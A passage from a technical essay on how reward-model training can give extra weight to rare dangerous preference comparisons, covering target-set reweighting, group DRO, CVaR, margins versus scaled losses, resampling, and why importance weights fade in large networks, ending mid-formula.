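Driss and colleagues used targets of 3,000 and 6,796 comparisons, and DORM's validation sets had 3,500 to 10,000 examples. A developer with 200 dangerous comparisons has to divide them between training, the target, deciding when to stop training, and the final test.

In one of Driss and colleagues' experiments, the target was a set of expert questions and the training data was the full set of votes. Even 3,000 target comparisons were too few. The first few weight updates lowered the test loss, but further updates overfitted the target. The method adjusted about 52 weights for every target comparison. With 100,000 training comparisons and 100 dangerous ones as the target, it would adjust 1,000 weights per target comparison.

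A small target worked better when plenty of similar comparisons remained in the training data. The team tried several ways of dividing a fixed supply of science, mathematics and coding comparisons between the target and the training data. At every supply size, the best split was 250 for the target and the rest for training. But even the smallest supply, about 1,700, left about 1,450 for training, and the team used 100 other comparisons to decide when to stop.

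Learning fewer numbers reduces the risk of overfitting. Driss and colleagues also used a formula with 4,609 adjustable parameters to calculate each weight from a numerical summary of the prompt and both responses. This worked about as well as learning each weight separately, and the formula also helped on new comparisons and in models with up to 7 billion parameters. It may not suit the most worrying comparisons, though, because two long plans, one of which contains a single destructive command, could have nearly the same summary as two harmless plans.

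With about 100 target comparisons, it seems safer to learn a single weight for all dangerous comparisons, or one for each broad kind of danger. This is close to the sweep described earlier, but an optimiser selects the weights.

A minimum weight is also worth having, because comparisons about a danger could quickly lose all their influence if the target set contained no examples of it. In Driss and colleagues' main experiment, each update moved a weight by a fixed 0.1, so a weight could fall from 1 to 0 in a single run of ten segments but needed ten runs to reach 11.

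### Putting weight on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, needs no target set. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced it in 2020. The developer divides the training data into groups, and the model minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g = 1.$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$ and $q_g$ is the group's share of the total weight. *TPO* (2026) points out that the comparisons within each group stay the same. The method can prepare a model for a higher share of known dangers, but not for new ones.

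Training alternates between updating the model and updating the shares. After each batch, the shares change according to

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}},$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed. Suppose the dangerous and ordinary groups each start with a share of one half, and $\eta$ is 0.1. The model has a gap of −1 on dangerous comparisons and 1 on ordinary ones, for losses of 1.313 and 0.313. One update multiplies the first share by $e^{0.1313}$, or 1.140, and the second by $e^{0.0313}$, or 1.032. After rescaling, the dangerous group has 52.5% of the weight. If the losses stayed the same, it would have 73% after ten updates and over 99% after fifty.

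These are very large weights, since even equal shares amount to a loss weight of 499 in the running example.

The method can also shift weight away from the dangerous group too early, because groups differ in how low their loss can go. If people agree on ordinary comparisons only 75% of the time, no model can get the expected loss on them below 0.562. When every label in the dangerous group favours the safe behaviour, a gap of 0.28 already brings that group's loss down to 0.562. At any larger gap, the ordinary group has the higher loss and gains weight. But the hospital agent needs a gap of 0.92, even with β at 0.1.

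Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, address this problem by comparing the loss on each dataset with an achievable level. They trained policies by direct preference optimisation, starting with a separate specialist for each dataset. They then trained a combined model on all the datasets, giving more weight to those where its loss exceeded the specialist's by a larger margin. One version of the method adjusts the loss weights, and the other adjusts how often each dataset is sampled.

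The table shows the results for a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data, and for a mix of chat, coding and harmlessness data. AlpacaEval measures helpfulness, and Toxigen measures the share of responses that are not toxic.

| Training method | AlpacaEval, two datasets | Toxigen, two datasets | Toxigen, three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data combined | 6.90% | 99.99% | 99.91% |
| Equal sampling from each dataset | 15.51% | 99.93% | 99.99% |
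| Adaptive loss weights | 16.21% | 99.74% | 95.91% |
| Adaptive sampling | 16.88% | 99.99% | 99.80% |

Ordinary training had already nearly eliminated toxic responses, so adaptive weighting improved helpfulness instead, and equal sampling achieved most of that improvement. With three datasets, adaptive loss weights raised the average score across all benchmarks from 50.95 to 54.38, but the rate of toxic responses rose from 0.09% to 4.09%. This was probably because harmlessness was easy to learn, so the method moved weight to chat and coding.

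The group that is hardest to learn may not be the most dangerous. *STaR-DRO* (2026) proposes extending a related method to preference training, for groups that are harder, noisier or rarer than the rest, but does not distinguish between these three cases. A developer who uses such a method should give the dangerous group a minimum share of the total weight, however low its loss falls.

Corrado and colleagues' approach also needs specialists that generalise. A specialist trained on 200 dangerous comparisons might memorise them, and its near-zero loss would then be a poor standard for the combined model.

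### The worst fraction of outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) avoids the need for groups. It is the mean of the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the average loss on the worst 10% of comparisons. For a fraction $\alpha$ and losses $\ell$, one way to write it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell - t,\,0)\big] \right\}.$$

The best $t$ is the cutoff between the worst fraction and the rest. Training on CVaR gives comparisons with losses above the cutoff a weight of $1/\alpha$ and those below it a weight of zero.

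Wrong or disputed labels can easily fill the worst fraction. Suppose a model has a gap of 3 on ordinary comparisons, but 5% of the labels contradict it. Those 4,990 comparisons each have a loss of 3.05, while the 200 dangerous comparisons, if their gap is −1, each have a loss of 1.31. The worst 1% then contains no dangerous comparisons. The worst 10% contains all 200, but they make up only 2% of it, while the contradictory labels make up half. CVaR would be more useful within a group of dangerous comparisons whose labels specialists had checked, although the worst 10% of 200 is only 20 comparisons.

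Some evidence suggests that worst-case training can help a reward model. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons to perform well even if the mix of data shifted in the worst possible way, up to a set limit. The RewardBench score improved as the limit rose to 0.2, then declined. Accuracy on one reasoning subset improved by 23.4%. These gains show that the approach can work on general preference data, but they don't show that it finds rare dangers.

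Some worst-case methods vary the preference rate instead of the mix of comparisons. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does this for policies. If $q$ is the estimated probability that people prefer one response, the method considers every probability $p$ with

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho,$$

and trains on the one that gives the highest loss. With $\rho$ at 0.04, the probability can move by 10 percentage points when people are evenly split, but by only 2 points when 99% agree. The largest changes therefore affect the most ambiguous pairs. For a clear danger, the method lowers the target rate from 99% to 97%, which shrinks the target gap from 4.6 to 3.5. That protects against wrong labels, but it works against a developer who wants a larger gap.

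Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, applied CVaR and related risk measures to a policy trained by self-play. In ordinary self-play of this kind, the policy maximises the average probability that people prefer its response to one from a copy of itself. Horwitz and colleagues replaced the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad results. Suppose one response has a 60% chance of beating every opposing response, while another always beats 60% of them and loses to the rest. Both win 60% of the time on average, but against the worst 40% of opposing responses, the first still wins 60% of the time and the second never wins.

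They report that safety win rates improved consistently across held-out groups of harms, with no statistically significant drop in the overall preference win rate. This is encouraging for policies, but a safety win rate measures how often one response is judged safer than another, not how often a policy causes a catastrophe. The main version of the method also measures risk by lost comparisons, so a loss caused by a spelling mistake can count as much as one caused by lethal advice. Other versions apply the risk measure across prompts or groups, and the groups could be categories of harm.

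### Tests closest to catastrophic behaviour

None of these experiments treated catastrophic comparisons as a separate target or group. The table lists what each team trained and the test that came closest to doing so.

| Source | Model trained | What the method weights | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driss and colleagues | Reward model | Each comparison | None; the targets were expert questions and technical subjects |
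| Wang and colleagues | Reward model | Each comparison | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones |
| Zhang and colleagues, DORM | Reward model | Each dataset | General safety comparisons |
| Corrado and colleagues | Policy | Each dataset | Toxic language |
| Horwitz and colleagues | Policy | Unfavourable preference outcomes | Held-out groups of harms |

Corrado and colleagues probably had some severe cases in their training data, because their harmlessness comparisons came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which has three severity levels. But they treated the whole dataset as one group, so a comparison about an online prank and one about an attack on national infrastructure received the same group weight. A direct test would be to put the severe comparisons in their own group and report the results on new severe cases separately.

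## Putting the weight into the loss

Once a developer has chosen a number for a dangerous comparison, they can use it to multiply the comparison's loss or to draw the comparison more often when filling batches. They can also leave the weight at 1 and subtract a margin from the reward gap inside the loss. With weight $w$, margin $m$ and reward gap $\Delta$, the two modified losses are

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -w\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m).$$

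Over many batches, drawing a comparison $w$ times as often adds up to multiplying its loss by $w$. The names for these methods vary between papers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses "Bradley-Terry loss with margin" for a formula that multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10, so it helps to check whether the number in a formula multiplies the loss or is a margin inside it.

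The gradient factor is $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ under the plain loss, $w(1-\sigma(\Delta))$ with a weight and $1-\sigma(\Delta-m)$ with a margin.

| Reward gap | Plain loss | Weight of 3 | Margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.142 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.807 | 0.881 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 2.193 | 0.982 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 2.858 | 0.998 |

The weight triples the gradient at every gap $\Delta$. A margin $m$ multiplies the plain loss's gradient by $(1+e^{\Delta})/(1+e^{\Delta-m})$, which grows with the gap. This factor is close to 1 for a badly misranked pair, where the plain loss's gradient is already nearly at its maximum. With a margin of 3, it is about 10 at a gap of 3 and approaches $e^m$, or about 20, as the gap grows.

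If the reward model ranks held-out dangerous comparisons backwards, weighting them is the more direct remedy. Adding a margin is more direct if the model ranks them correctly but with too small a reward gap to guide the policy.

### How large a gap each method produces

Take a single dangerous pair with a correct label, and add a penalty of $0.005\Delta^2$ to its loss to keep the scores small. As before, training stops where pull and penalty balance:

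$$w\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta-m)\big) = 0.01\,\Delta.$$

| Weight | Margin | Final gap | Implied preference for the safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.36 | 96.6% |
| 10 | 0 | 5.25 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 7.23 | 99.93% |
| 1 | 3 | 5.79 | 99.7% |

Each tenfold increase in the weight again adds only about 2 to the gap. At large gaps $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is close to $e^{-\Delta}$, so increasing the gap by $\log w$ cancels a weight of $w$. A weight of 10 would therefore increase the gap by 2.3, but the growing penalty reduces this slightly. The same approximation explains the last row, since a margin of 3 acts on a well-ranked pair like a weight of $e^3$, or about 20, which would give a gap of 5.84.

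With β at 1, the hospital agent needs a gap of 9.2, which in this example takes either a weight of about 910 or a margin of about 6.9. The advantage of the margin is that the gradient factor never exceeds 1, whereas a weight of 910 could raise it to almost 910 if the model misranked the pair.

But this limit also means that a margin can fail where a weight would succeed. In the earlier example with a stronger penalty, 200 dangerous comparisons shared one gap, $\Delta$, and the penalty pulled back with a strength of $100\Delta$. Without weights, the comparisons can pull with a total strength of at most 200, so no margin could raise the gap above 2.

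Margins and weights also respond differently to conflicting labels. If 5% of the labels favour the dangerous behaviour and there is no penalty, the reward gap that minimises the loss is 2.9 at any weight. A margin of 3, applied whichever behaviour wins, raises it to 5.9. This can offset a few mistaken labels, but it also exaggerates real disagreement. Where only 60% of people prefer one behaviour, the same margin raises the gap from 0.4 to 2.3. If most labellers have missed a danger, the margin strengthens their mistake. A developer should therefore add large margins only to comparisons whose labels specialists have checked.

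### Experiments with preference strength

Experiments on these losses have mostly used strength of preference, meaning how much better annotators thought one response was. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models, tested a margin based on such ratings in a reward model for helpfulness. The margin improved accuracy on pairs where one response was clearly better. A larger margin improved it further but also pushed scores towards two extremes. Meta dropped the margin a year later because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the improvements diminished after the data had grown. Lambert notes that the most common practice is still to discard preference strength and keep only which response won.

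*HelpSteer2-Preference*, from a team at Nvidia, has the most direct comparison of all three losses in a large reward model. The team trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on the same 6,766 pairs. Annotators had marked the winner of each pair as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3), and the team used that number as either the margin or the weight. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

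| Loss | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
| Margin | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 |
| Scaled | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |

The margin gave the best safety score, but its losses elsewhere cancelled the gain. Scaling improved safety by 2.7 points and gave the best overall score. To explain this, the team calculated the loss on pairs with different gaps. For a pair marked "much better", the figures are:

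| Reward gap | Plain | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0486 | 0.6931 | 0.1458 |
| 1 | 0.3133 | 2.1269 | 0.9399 |
| −1 | 1.3133 | 4.0181 | 3.9399 |
| −3 | 3.0486 | 6.0025 | 9.1458 |

They argue that a margin puts such a high loss on correctly ranked pairs that the model may move away from correct predictions. This is only partly convincing, because the gradient on such a pair still pushes the pair's reward gap in the right direction. Any harm would have to come from its effect on other comparisons, through the parameters they share.

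The way the team selected its models may also partly explain the differences. They tuned the learning rate separately for each loss, which is fair, but they also used RewardBench to choose between saved versions of each model, and they report one score per loss with no measure of spread. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the safety scores were 93.7 with the plain loss, 94.0 with the margin and 94.3 with scaling. The better starting point raised the plain model's safety score by 3.2 points, more than scaling had without it, and the modified losses then added very little.

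Strength of preference also differs from severity of harm. The annotation guidelines call for "much better" when only one answer is correct, but also when the answers have major differences in readability and formatting. In one of their examples, a response is much worse partly because its list starts with a capital D when the user asked for lower-case letters. The dataset excluded unsafe prompts and responses, so the safety gains came without extra weight on dangerous comparisons. The experiment also used no weight above 3, whereas a developer might consider 50 or 100 for a rare catastrophe.

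Nvidia's next dataset had more than 40,000 comparisons, again without unsafe content. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the scaled loss because of the earlier result and did not compare the losses again. They also stopped using RewardBench because the best models already scored above 95% on it and some of its pairs had formatting differences that revealed which answer was right.

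Two other teams did compare all three losses. Xie and colleagues trained reward models with 2 and 3 billion parameters on 80,000 comparisons. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, applied the losses to direct preference optimisation, so they trained policies and calculated the reward gaps from them. Their margins and weights came from AI ratings of the responses. The table lists the RewardBench safety scores.

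| Experiment | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 70B | 90.5 | 94.6 | 93.2 |
| The same, from a helpfulness model | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.3 |
| Xie and colleagues, 2B | 78.0 | 78.7 | 77.6 |
| Xie and colleagues, 3B | 81.7 | 81.3 | 84.1 |
| Chittepu and colleagues, 3B policy, main dataset | 71.5 | 75.7 | 75.5 |
| The same, 5,000 comparisons | 64.1 | 63.7 | 64.9 |

Policies with similar safety scores can behave differently. In Chittepu and colleagues' main experiment, a larger reward model scored the margin-trained policy's responses higher than the plain policy's 61.3% of the time, compared with only 53.7% for the policy trained with the scaled loss.

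*Beyond Binary Preferences* compares margins with scaling in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each trained on each of the two Nvidia datasets. It doesn't compare margins with the plain loss. Margins and scaling each had the higher RewardBench safety score in three of the six settings, with differences of up to 13 points. Scaling had the higher average score in five of the six. These results don't establish that either loss is better for safety, let alone for rare catastrophes, so a developer should include both in the sweep over weights and judge them on held-out dangerous comparisons.

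### Margins without hand-picked numbers

Some methods learn the margins instead. Chittepu and colleagues asked which of two preferences was stronger, then used the current reward gap of the weaker one as the margin for the stronger:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\Delta_{\text{strong}} - \Delta_{\text{weak}}\big).$$

$\Delta_{\text{weak}}$ was treated as a constant in each update, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by ranking the weaker pair backwards. It was also limited to a set range so that the loss could not explode.

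This suits dangerous comparisons in one respect, because a specialist who may find it hard to choose between margins of 5 and 8 can easily say that the difference between listing files and wiping backups is bigger than the difference between a polite answer and a curt one. But the results were uneven. When the team paired preferences at random, the safety score was 81.9 in the main experiment, well above the scores for the other losses, but 62.5 with 5,000 comparisons, below all of them.

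The choice of pairs also affected the results. When every preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, accuracy on test comparisons rose to 80%, from 71% with the plain loss. But the model did worse on strong preferences, and its responses won less often than those of the version with random pairs. This way of choosing pairs would therefore be a poor choice for a developer concerned with danger.

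*Beyond Binary Preferences* proposes learning thresholds that divide the reward gap $\Delta$ into levels such as "slightly better" and "much better". If $\zeta_k$ is the upper threshold of level $k$, the probability that an annotator chooses level $k$ or lower is $\sigma(\zeta_k-\Delta)$. Training adjusts the thresholds and the scores together. On RewardBench, one 8-billion-parameter model made 282 mistakes with this method and 433 with the plain loss. The average size of a wrong gap fell from 3.8 to 0.5. Part of that fall may only reflect a smaller scale for all the scores, which would not help a policy if the developer then reduced β to match. The method had the best safety score in two of the six settings.

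### Multiplying the loss or repeating the comparison

Multiplying a comparison's loss by 100 has the same average effect as drawing it 100 times as often, but the two methods behave very differently when training uses batches. If 0.2% of comparisons are dangerous, a random batch of 512 contains none of them about 36% of the time. With the batch size of 128 used for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the figure is 77%.

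A dangerous comparison can dominate the batch it appears in. Suppose it has a weight of 100 and a gap of −1, while the 511 ordinary comparisons each have a weight of 1 and a gap of 1. That one comparison supplies 35% of the total gradient weight. It may have even more influence on the direction of the update, since the ordinary gradients partly cancel each other out.

Gradient clipping, a common safeguard against unstable training, shrinks a batch's gradient to a set limit if it is longer than that. If the heavy comparison makes the gradient ten times as long as the limit, clipping divides every comparison's contribution by ten. The weight of 100 then acts more like a weight of 10, and the ordinary comparisons in that batch also lose nine tenths of their influence.

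An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, worked out how much noise each method adds. Let $f$ be a group's share of the data and $a$ the share of influence the developer wants it to have. The group's contribution to the mean squared gradient is proportional to $a^2/f$ if the developer multiplies its loss, but only to $a$ if the developer draws it more often. In the running example, a weight of 100 gives an $a$ of 16.7%, and multiplying the loss makes the contribution 83 times as large as drawing the group more often would.

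They also showed that this noise can move training away from the better solution. In their example, a single parameter can settle at −1 or 1, and 1 is better. The group that favours 1 should have 60% of the influence but supplies only 10% of the data, so each of its examples gets a weight of 6. At a learning rate of 0.5, the weighted run started near 1 and ended up at −1 after a few steps, while the resampled run stayed near 1. Their stability condition implies that the learning rate must be below 2 with resampling, but below 0.33 (2 divided by the weight) with weighting. Real reward models are far more complicated, but the example is a reason to lower the learning rate when testing a large weight.

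A large weight can make a single step go far past the gap at which the gradient would have become small. Suppose a step at weight 1 raises the gap $\Delta$ by $1-\sigma(\Delta)$. Starting from a gap of 0, one step at weight 100 raises it to 50. Splitting that step into many tiny ones, and recalculating the gradient after each, raises it only to about 4.6.

The updates in Karampatziakis and Langford's *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates* (2010) avoid this by making one step at weight $2h$ equal to two steps at weight $h$. *Implicit Interpretation of Importance Weight Aware Updates* (2023) explains that an example with weight $h$ should act like $h$ copies of itself. These updates are for linear models and do not carry over directly to deep networks, but repeating the comparison in separate batches has a similar effect.

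Repeating examples can cause overfitting. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods for machine translation in *Upsample or Upweight?*, using 600,000 English–Romanian sentence pairs and tens of millions in a more common language. In one test, drawing the Romanian pairs more often reduced the variance of the gradient's length from 2.25 to 0.62. It also made training converge faster, but with aggressive oversampling the model overfitted the Romanian data before it had finished learning the other language. With enough training, both methods reached the same validation loss.

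The team compromised by oversampling heavily at first and returning to ordinary sampling later. Compared with ordinary sampling throughout, this raised translation quality by 3.1 BLEU points for rare languages and lowered it by 0.2 for common ones.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* reports drastically higher validation loss after just a second pass over 6,766 pairs. A developer with 200 dangerous comparisons has far fewer to repeat, and drawing them 100 times as often means showing the model each one about 100 times while it sees each ordinary comparison once.

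It seems sensible to split a large weight between the two methods. Drawing each dangerous comparison ten times as often and multiplying its loss by 10 gives a total weight of 100. A batch of 512 then contains about ten dangerous comparisons, and almost always at least one, so no single one dominates. The model still sees each of them ten times, which is enough to memorise some, so the developer should stop training early if the loss on held-out dangerous comparisons starts to rise. If the total weight is only 5 or 10 and batches are large, multiplying the loss alone is simpler and probably works well enough.

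### Dangerous responses that look almost safe

A weight may also have to make up for the weak updates that Xie and colleagues found for pairs with similar internal representations. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the final internal states for the preferred and rejected behaviours, the gradient for the layer that produces the score has length

$$\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\lVert h_w - h_l\rVert.$$

For the rest of the network, they derive an upper bound on the update that also grows with this distance. Suppose the model misranks two dangerous pairs, each with a reward gap of −1. One pair contrasts a refusal with a set of instructions and has a distance of 10. The other contrasts two long plans that differ in one destructive command and has a distance of 1. The updates to the final layer have lengths of 7.3 and 0.73, so the pair of plans would need a weight of 10 to produce as large an update as the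 refusal pair.

A margin has the same problem. The reward gap is the product of the final layer's weights and the difference between the two plans' representations, $h_w-h_l$, so a small difference can produce a large gap only if the weights are large. Otherwise the network has to learn to move the representations further apart, which is slow because the pair produces only weak updates.

To correct for distance, Xie and colleagues multiplied each comparison's loss by

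$$\frac{\mu}{\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert+\epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is a running average of the distance and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With an average distance of 5, the pair of plans would get a weight of about 5 and the refusal pair 0.5. The distance is available from the ordinary calculation of the scores, so the method costs almost nothing.

On RewardBench, accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 points in all four combinations of model and dataset. Most of the extra correct answers were on pairs with small distances. Accuracy on safety pairs, which mostly have large distances, changed by between −1.1 and +2.5 points. On the harder RewardBench 2, one model's safety score rose from 49.6 to 54.0. None of these tests separately measured accuracy on plans with a hidden dangerous step, so the closest evidence comes from the reasoning pairs, where a single mistake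 can decide which response is better.

Gradient clipping is not a substitute for weighting pairs in the loss, because it scales down the gradient of a whole batch and leaves the relative influence of its pairs unchanged. In Xie and colleagues' test, clipping raised reasoning accuracy from 75.4% to 78.0%, compared with 80.7% for the distance correction.

A developer can multiply the distance correction by the danger weight, but should cap the product. Two behaviours may have nearly identical representations because they are equally good, and a large weight would then amplify an arbitrary label. In the example, the correction halves the weight of the refusal pair, so a danger weight of 10 would give that pair a combined weight of only 5.

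## Why weights can lose their effect in large networks

Loss weights determine which comparisons take priority when a reward model cannot rank them all correctly. If a network is large enough to rank every training pair correctly, this trade-off disappears, and with enough further training the weights stop affecting how the network ranks new pairs.

Weights can lose their effect because the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap $\Delta$ between the preferred and rejected responses' scores grows. Once every pair is in the right order, training can always lower the loss further by scaling up the scores. At large gaps the loss on a pair is close to $e^{-\Delta}$, so the pairs with the smallest gaps account for almost all of the remaining loss. Giving a pair a weight of $w$ then has about the same effect as subtracting $\log w$ from its gap. A weight of 100 subtracts about 4.6, which matters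 a lot at a gap of 5 but very little at a gap of 500.

Training then tends towards the maximum-margin solution, which makes the smallest gap as large as possible for a given overall size of the parameters. ("Margin" here has an older, geometric meaning, unrelated to the number subtracted inside the loss.) Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain why weights lose their effect in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* Giving a training example a weight of 10 is the same as including it ten times, and extra copies don't change any solution's smallest gap, so the maximum-margin solution stays the same.

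### An example with two features

Suppose a reward model scores each behaviour as $\theta_1$ times its speed plus $\theta_2$ times how recoverable its effects are. The training set has two comparisons. In the ordinary one, the preferred behaviour is one unit faster and equally recoverable, so the reward gap is $\theta_1$. In the dangerous one, the preferred behaviour is one unit more recoverable and equally fast, so the gap is $\theta_2$. The maximum-margin solution has $\theta_1=\theta_2$.

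Now give the dangerous comparison a weight of 10 and start both parameters at zero. After training for a time $t$ in very small gradient steps, the parameters satisfy

$$\theta_1 + e^{\theta_1} = 1 + t, \qquad \theta_2 + e^{\theta_2} = 1 + 10t.$$

| Training time | Ordinary gap $\theta_1$ | Dangerous gap $\theta_2$ | Ratio $\theta_2/\theta_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 2.18 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 4.57 | 2.1 |
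| 100 | 4.57 | 6.90 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 11.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 16.12 | 1.17 |

Suppose the safe plan in a new pair is 1.2 units slower than the dangerous one but one unit more recoverable. The model ranks the pair correctly only if the ratio is above 1.2. At a weight of 1, the ratio is always 1, so the model is always wrong. At a weight of 10, the model is right only until a training time of about 100,000. A weight of 100 delays the mistake until about 10 billion.

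The effect of weights can therefore take a long time to fade. In this example, their effect on the size of the gap doesn't fade at all, because the dangerous gap stays about 2.3 (the log of 10) above its value at a weight of 1. With β at 1, this difference divides the policy's odds of the dangerous behaviour by 10, however long the reward model has trained. But if the developer rescales the scores to a standard spread before training the policy, the advantage shrinks as the other gaps grow.

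### Experiments with images and sentences

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of weights also fades in practical networks. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cat images and 5,000 dog images for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, with nine random starts for each.

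Early in training, the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs followed the weights. By the end, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from no weighting. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave the same label to a given test image, compared with 78% of networks that shared a weighting and differed only in their random start. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first uses majority votes over the nine starts, which removes some noise. Still, changing the weights seems to have mattered little more than changing the random start.

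Weights also lost their effect when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the most extreme weights, the results took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

Byrd and Lipton also tested three common additions to training:

- L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, preserved part of the weights' effect.
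- Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training (half of them here), did not.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, preserved some effect in a second type of image network. When they removed it, the effect vanished.

The first two results fit the explanation above, because L2 regularisation stops the scores from growing without limit and dropout doesn't. Byrd and Lipton had no firm explanation for the third, since networks with batch normalisation still produced very large outputs.

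When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, the network could still fit the whole training set, and the weights again had little effect. The earlier calculation, in which an error rate of 5% holds the gap at 2.9, assumes that the model can't distinguish wrong labels from right ones, but a network that memorises individual pairs can fit both.

Vo (2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, using weights from 128:1 to 1:128 and training for 500 epochs. The weights had lost their effect by about epoch 230. L2 regularisation again restored part of it, but only when the training set had equal numbers of cats and dogs. When one class was up to 16 times rarer, the weights failed to correct the imbalance with or without L2 regularisation.

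This result is discouraging because the imbalanced case is closer to rare dangers. However, Vo used only three random starts and one penalty strength. In a much simpler dataset, with two features and a 10:1 imbalance, weights did help both a linear model and a small network.

### What the proofs cover

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that weights don't change where training ends up for linear models that can fit every example. After $t$ steps, the distance between the direction of the parameters and the maximum-margin direction is at most proportional to

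$$\frac{\log n + D(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $M$ limits how extreme the weights are, and $\gamma^*$ is the largest value the smallest gap can reach. The term $D(p^*\,\|\,w)$ measures the mismatch between the weights and $p^*$, which gives each example's share in determining the maximum-margin solution. Because the number of steps $t$ appears only inside a logarithm, halving the bound requires squaring $t$, for example from a thousand to a million.

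Training approaches its limit faster if the weights resemble $p^*$, which is concentrated on the examples that are hardest to get right. In a short run, extra weight on a pair of long plans that differ in one destructive command could therefore help, even if it would not change the limit.

Xu and colleagues also showed that weights have a lasting effect when a linear model can't fit every example, because the weights then determine the compromise between conflicting examples. The reward model that can only tell quick plans from slow ones is an example.

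Changing the weights during training doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, studied a broad class of methods that includes group DRO. ("ERM", or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training with equal weights.) Their simplest proof concerns a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared-error loss:

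1. Each gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. The weights affect only the multiples.
2. The total change in the parameters is therefore always a combination of the training inputs.
3. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits every example perfectly.
4. Any run whose training error falls to zero must end there, whatever weights it used along the way.

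Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide neural networks. They also showed that weak L2 regularisation doesn't restore the importance weights' effect. If the training loss can still fall below $\epsilon$, the weighted network's outputs end up within roughly $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the unweighted network's. They illustrated this with a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. With a penalty of 0.1, equal weights, fixed importance weights and group DRO all led to the same parameters. With a penalty of 10, the three methods led to different parameters, but the model no longer fitted the training images perfectly.

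These theorems assume unlimited training time. The results for neural networks also assume a network so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model, which may be a poor description of a language model during fine-tuning. Another assumption is that every weight settles at a value above zero. Discarding an example sets its weight to zero, so the model no longer has to fit it. This explains why Byrd and Lipton could shift their network's predictions by removing training images, even though they couldn't shift them back with weights.

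### Stopping early and penalising large scores

Early stopping ends training before the weights lose their effect. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues tested it on a small sample of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, in which the rarest of four groups had 33 of 3,255 images. With importance weights, test accuracy with the ordinary loss was 79.3% when they trained until the network fitted all the training data, and 84.9% when they stopped at the best weighted validation accuracy. They don't report an unweighted run with early stopping, so some of the gain may not come from the weights. Zhai and colleagues are sceptical of early stopping, and cite benchmark studies in which weighting methods did not significantly beat plain training even with it.

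Early stopping can be used for reward models without modification. The developer saves the model at intervals and keeps the version with the lowest loss on held-out dangerous comparisons, provided its accuracy on ordinary comparisons is acceptable.

Stronger regularisation also carries over, but it must keep the training loss visibly above zero. Byrd and Lipton complain that a weight's effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, which seems unrelated to it. A weight of 50 can have a large effect under one penalty and almost none under another, so a developer should tune the two together.

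### Changing the shape of the loss

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues blame the exponential tail of the loss, and propose one that falls more slowly at large gaps. In their main experiments, the loss at any gap of at least 1 is

$$L = \frac{1}{\Delta^{\alpha}},$$

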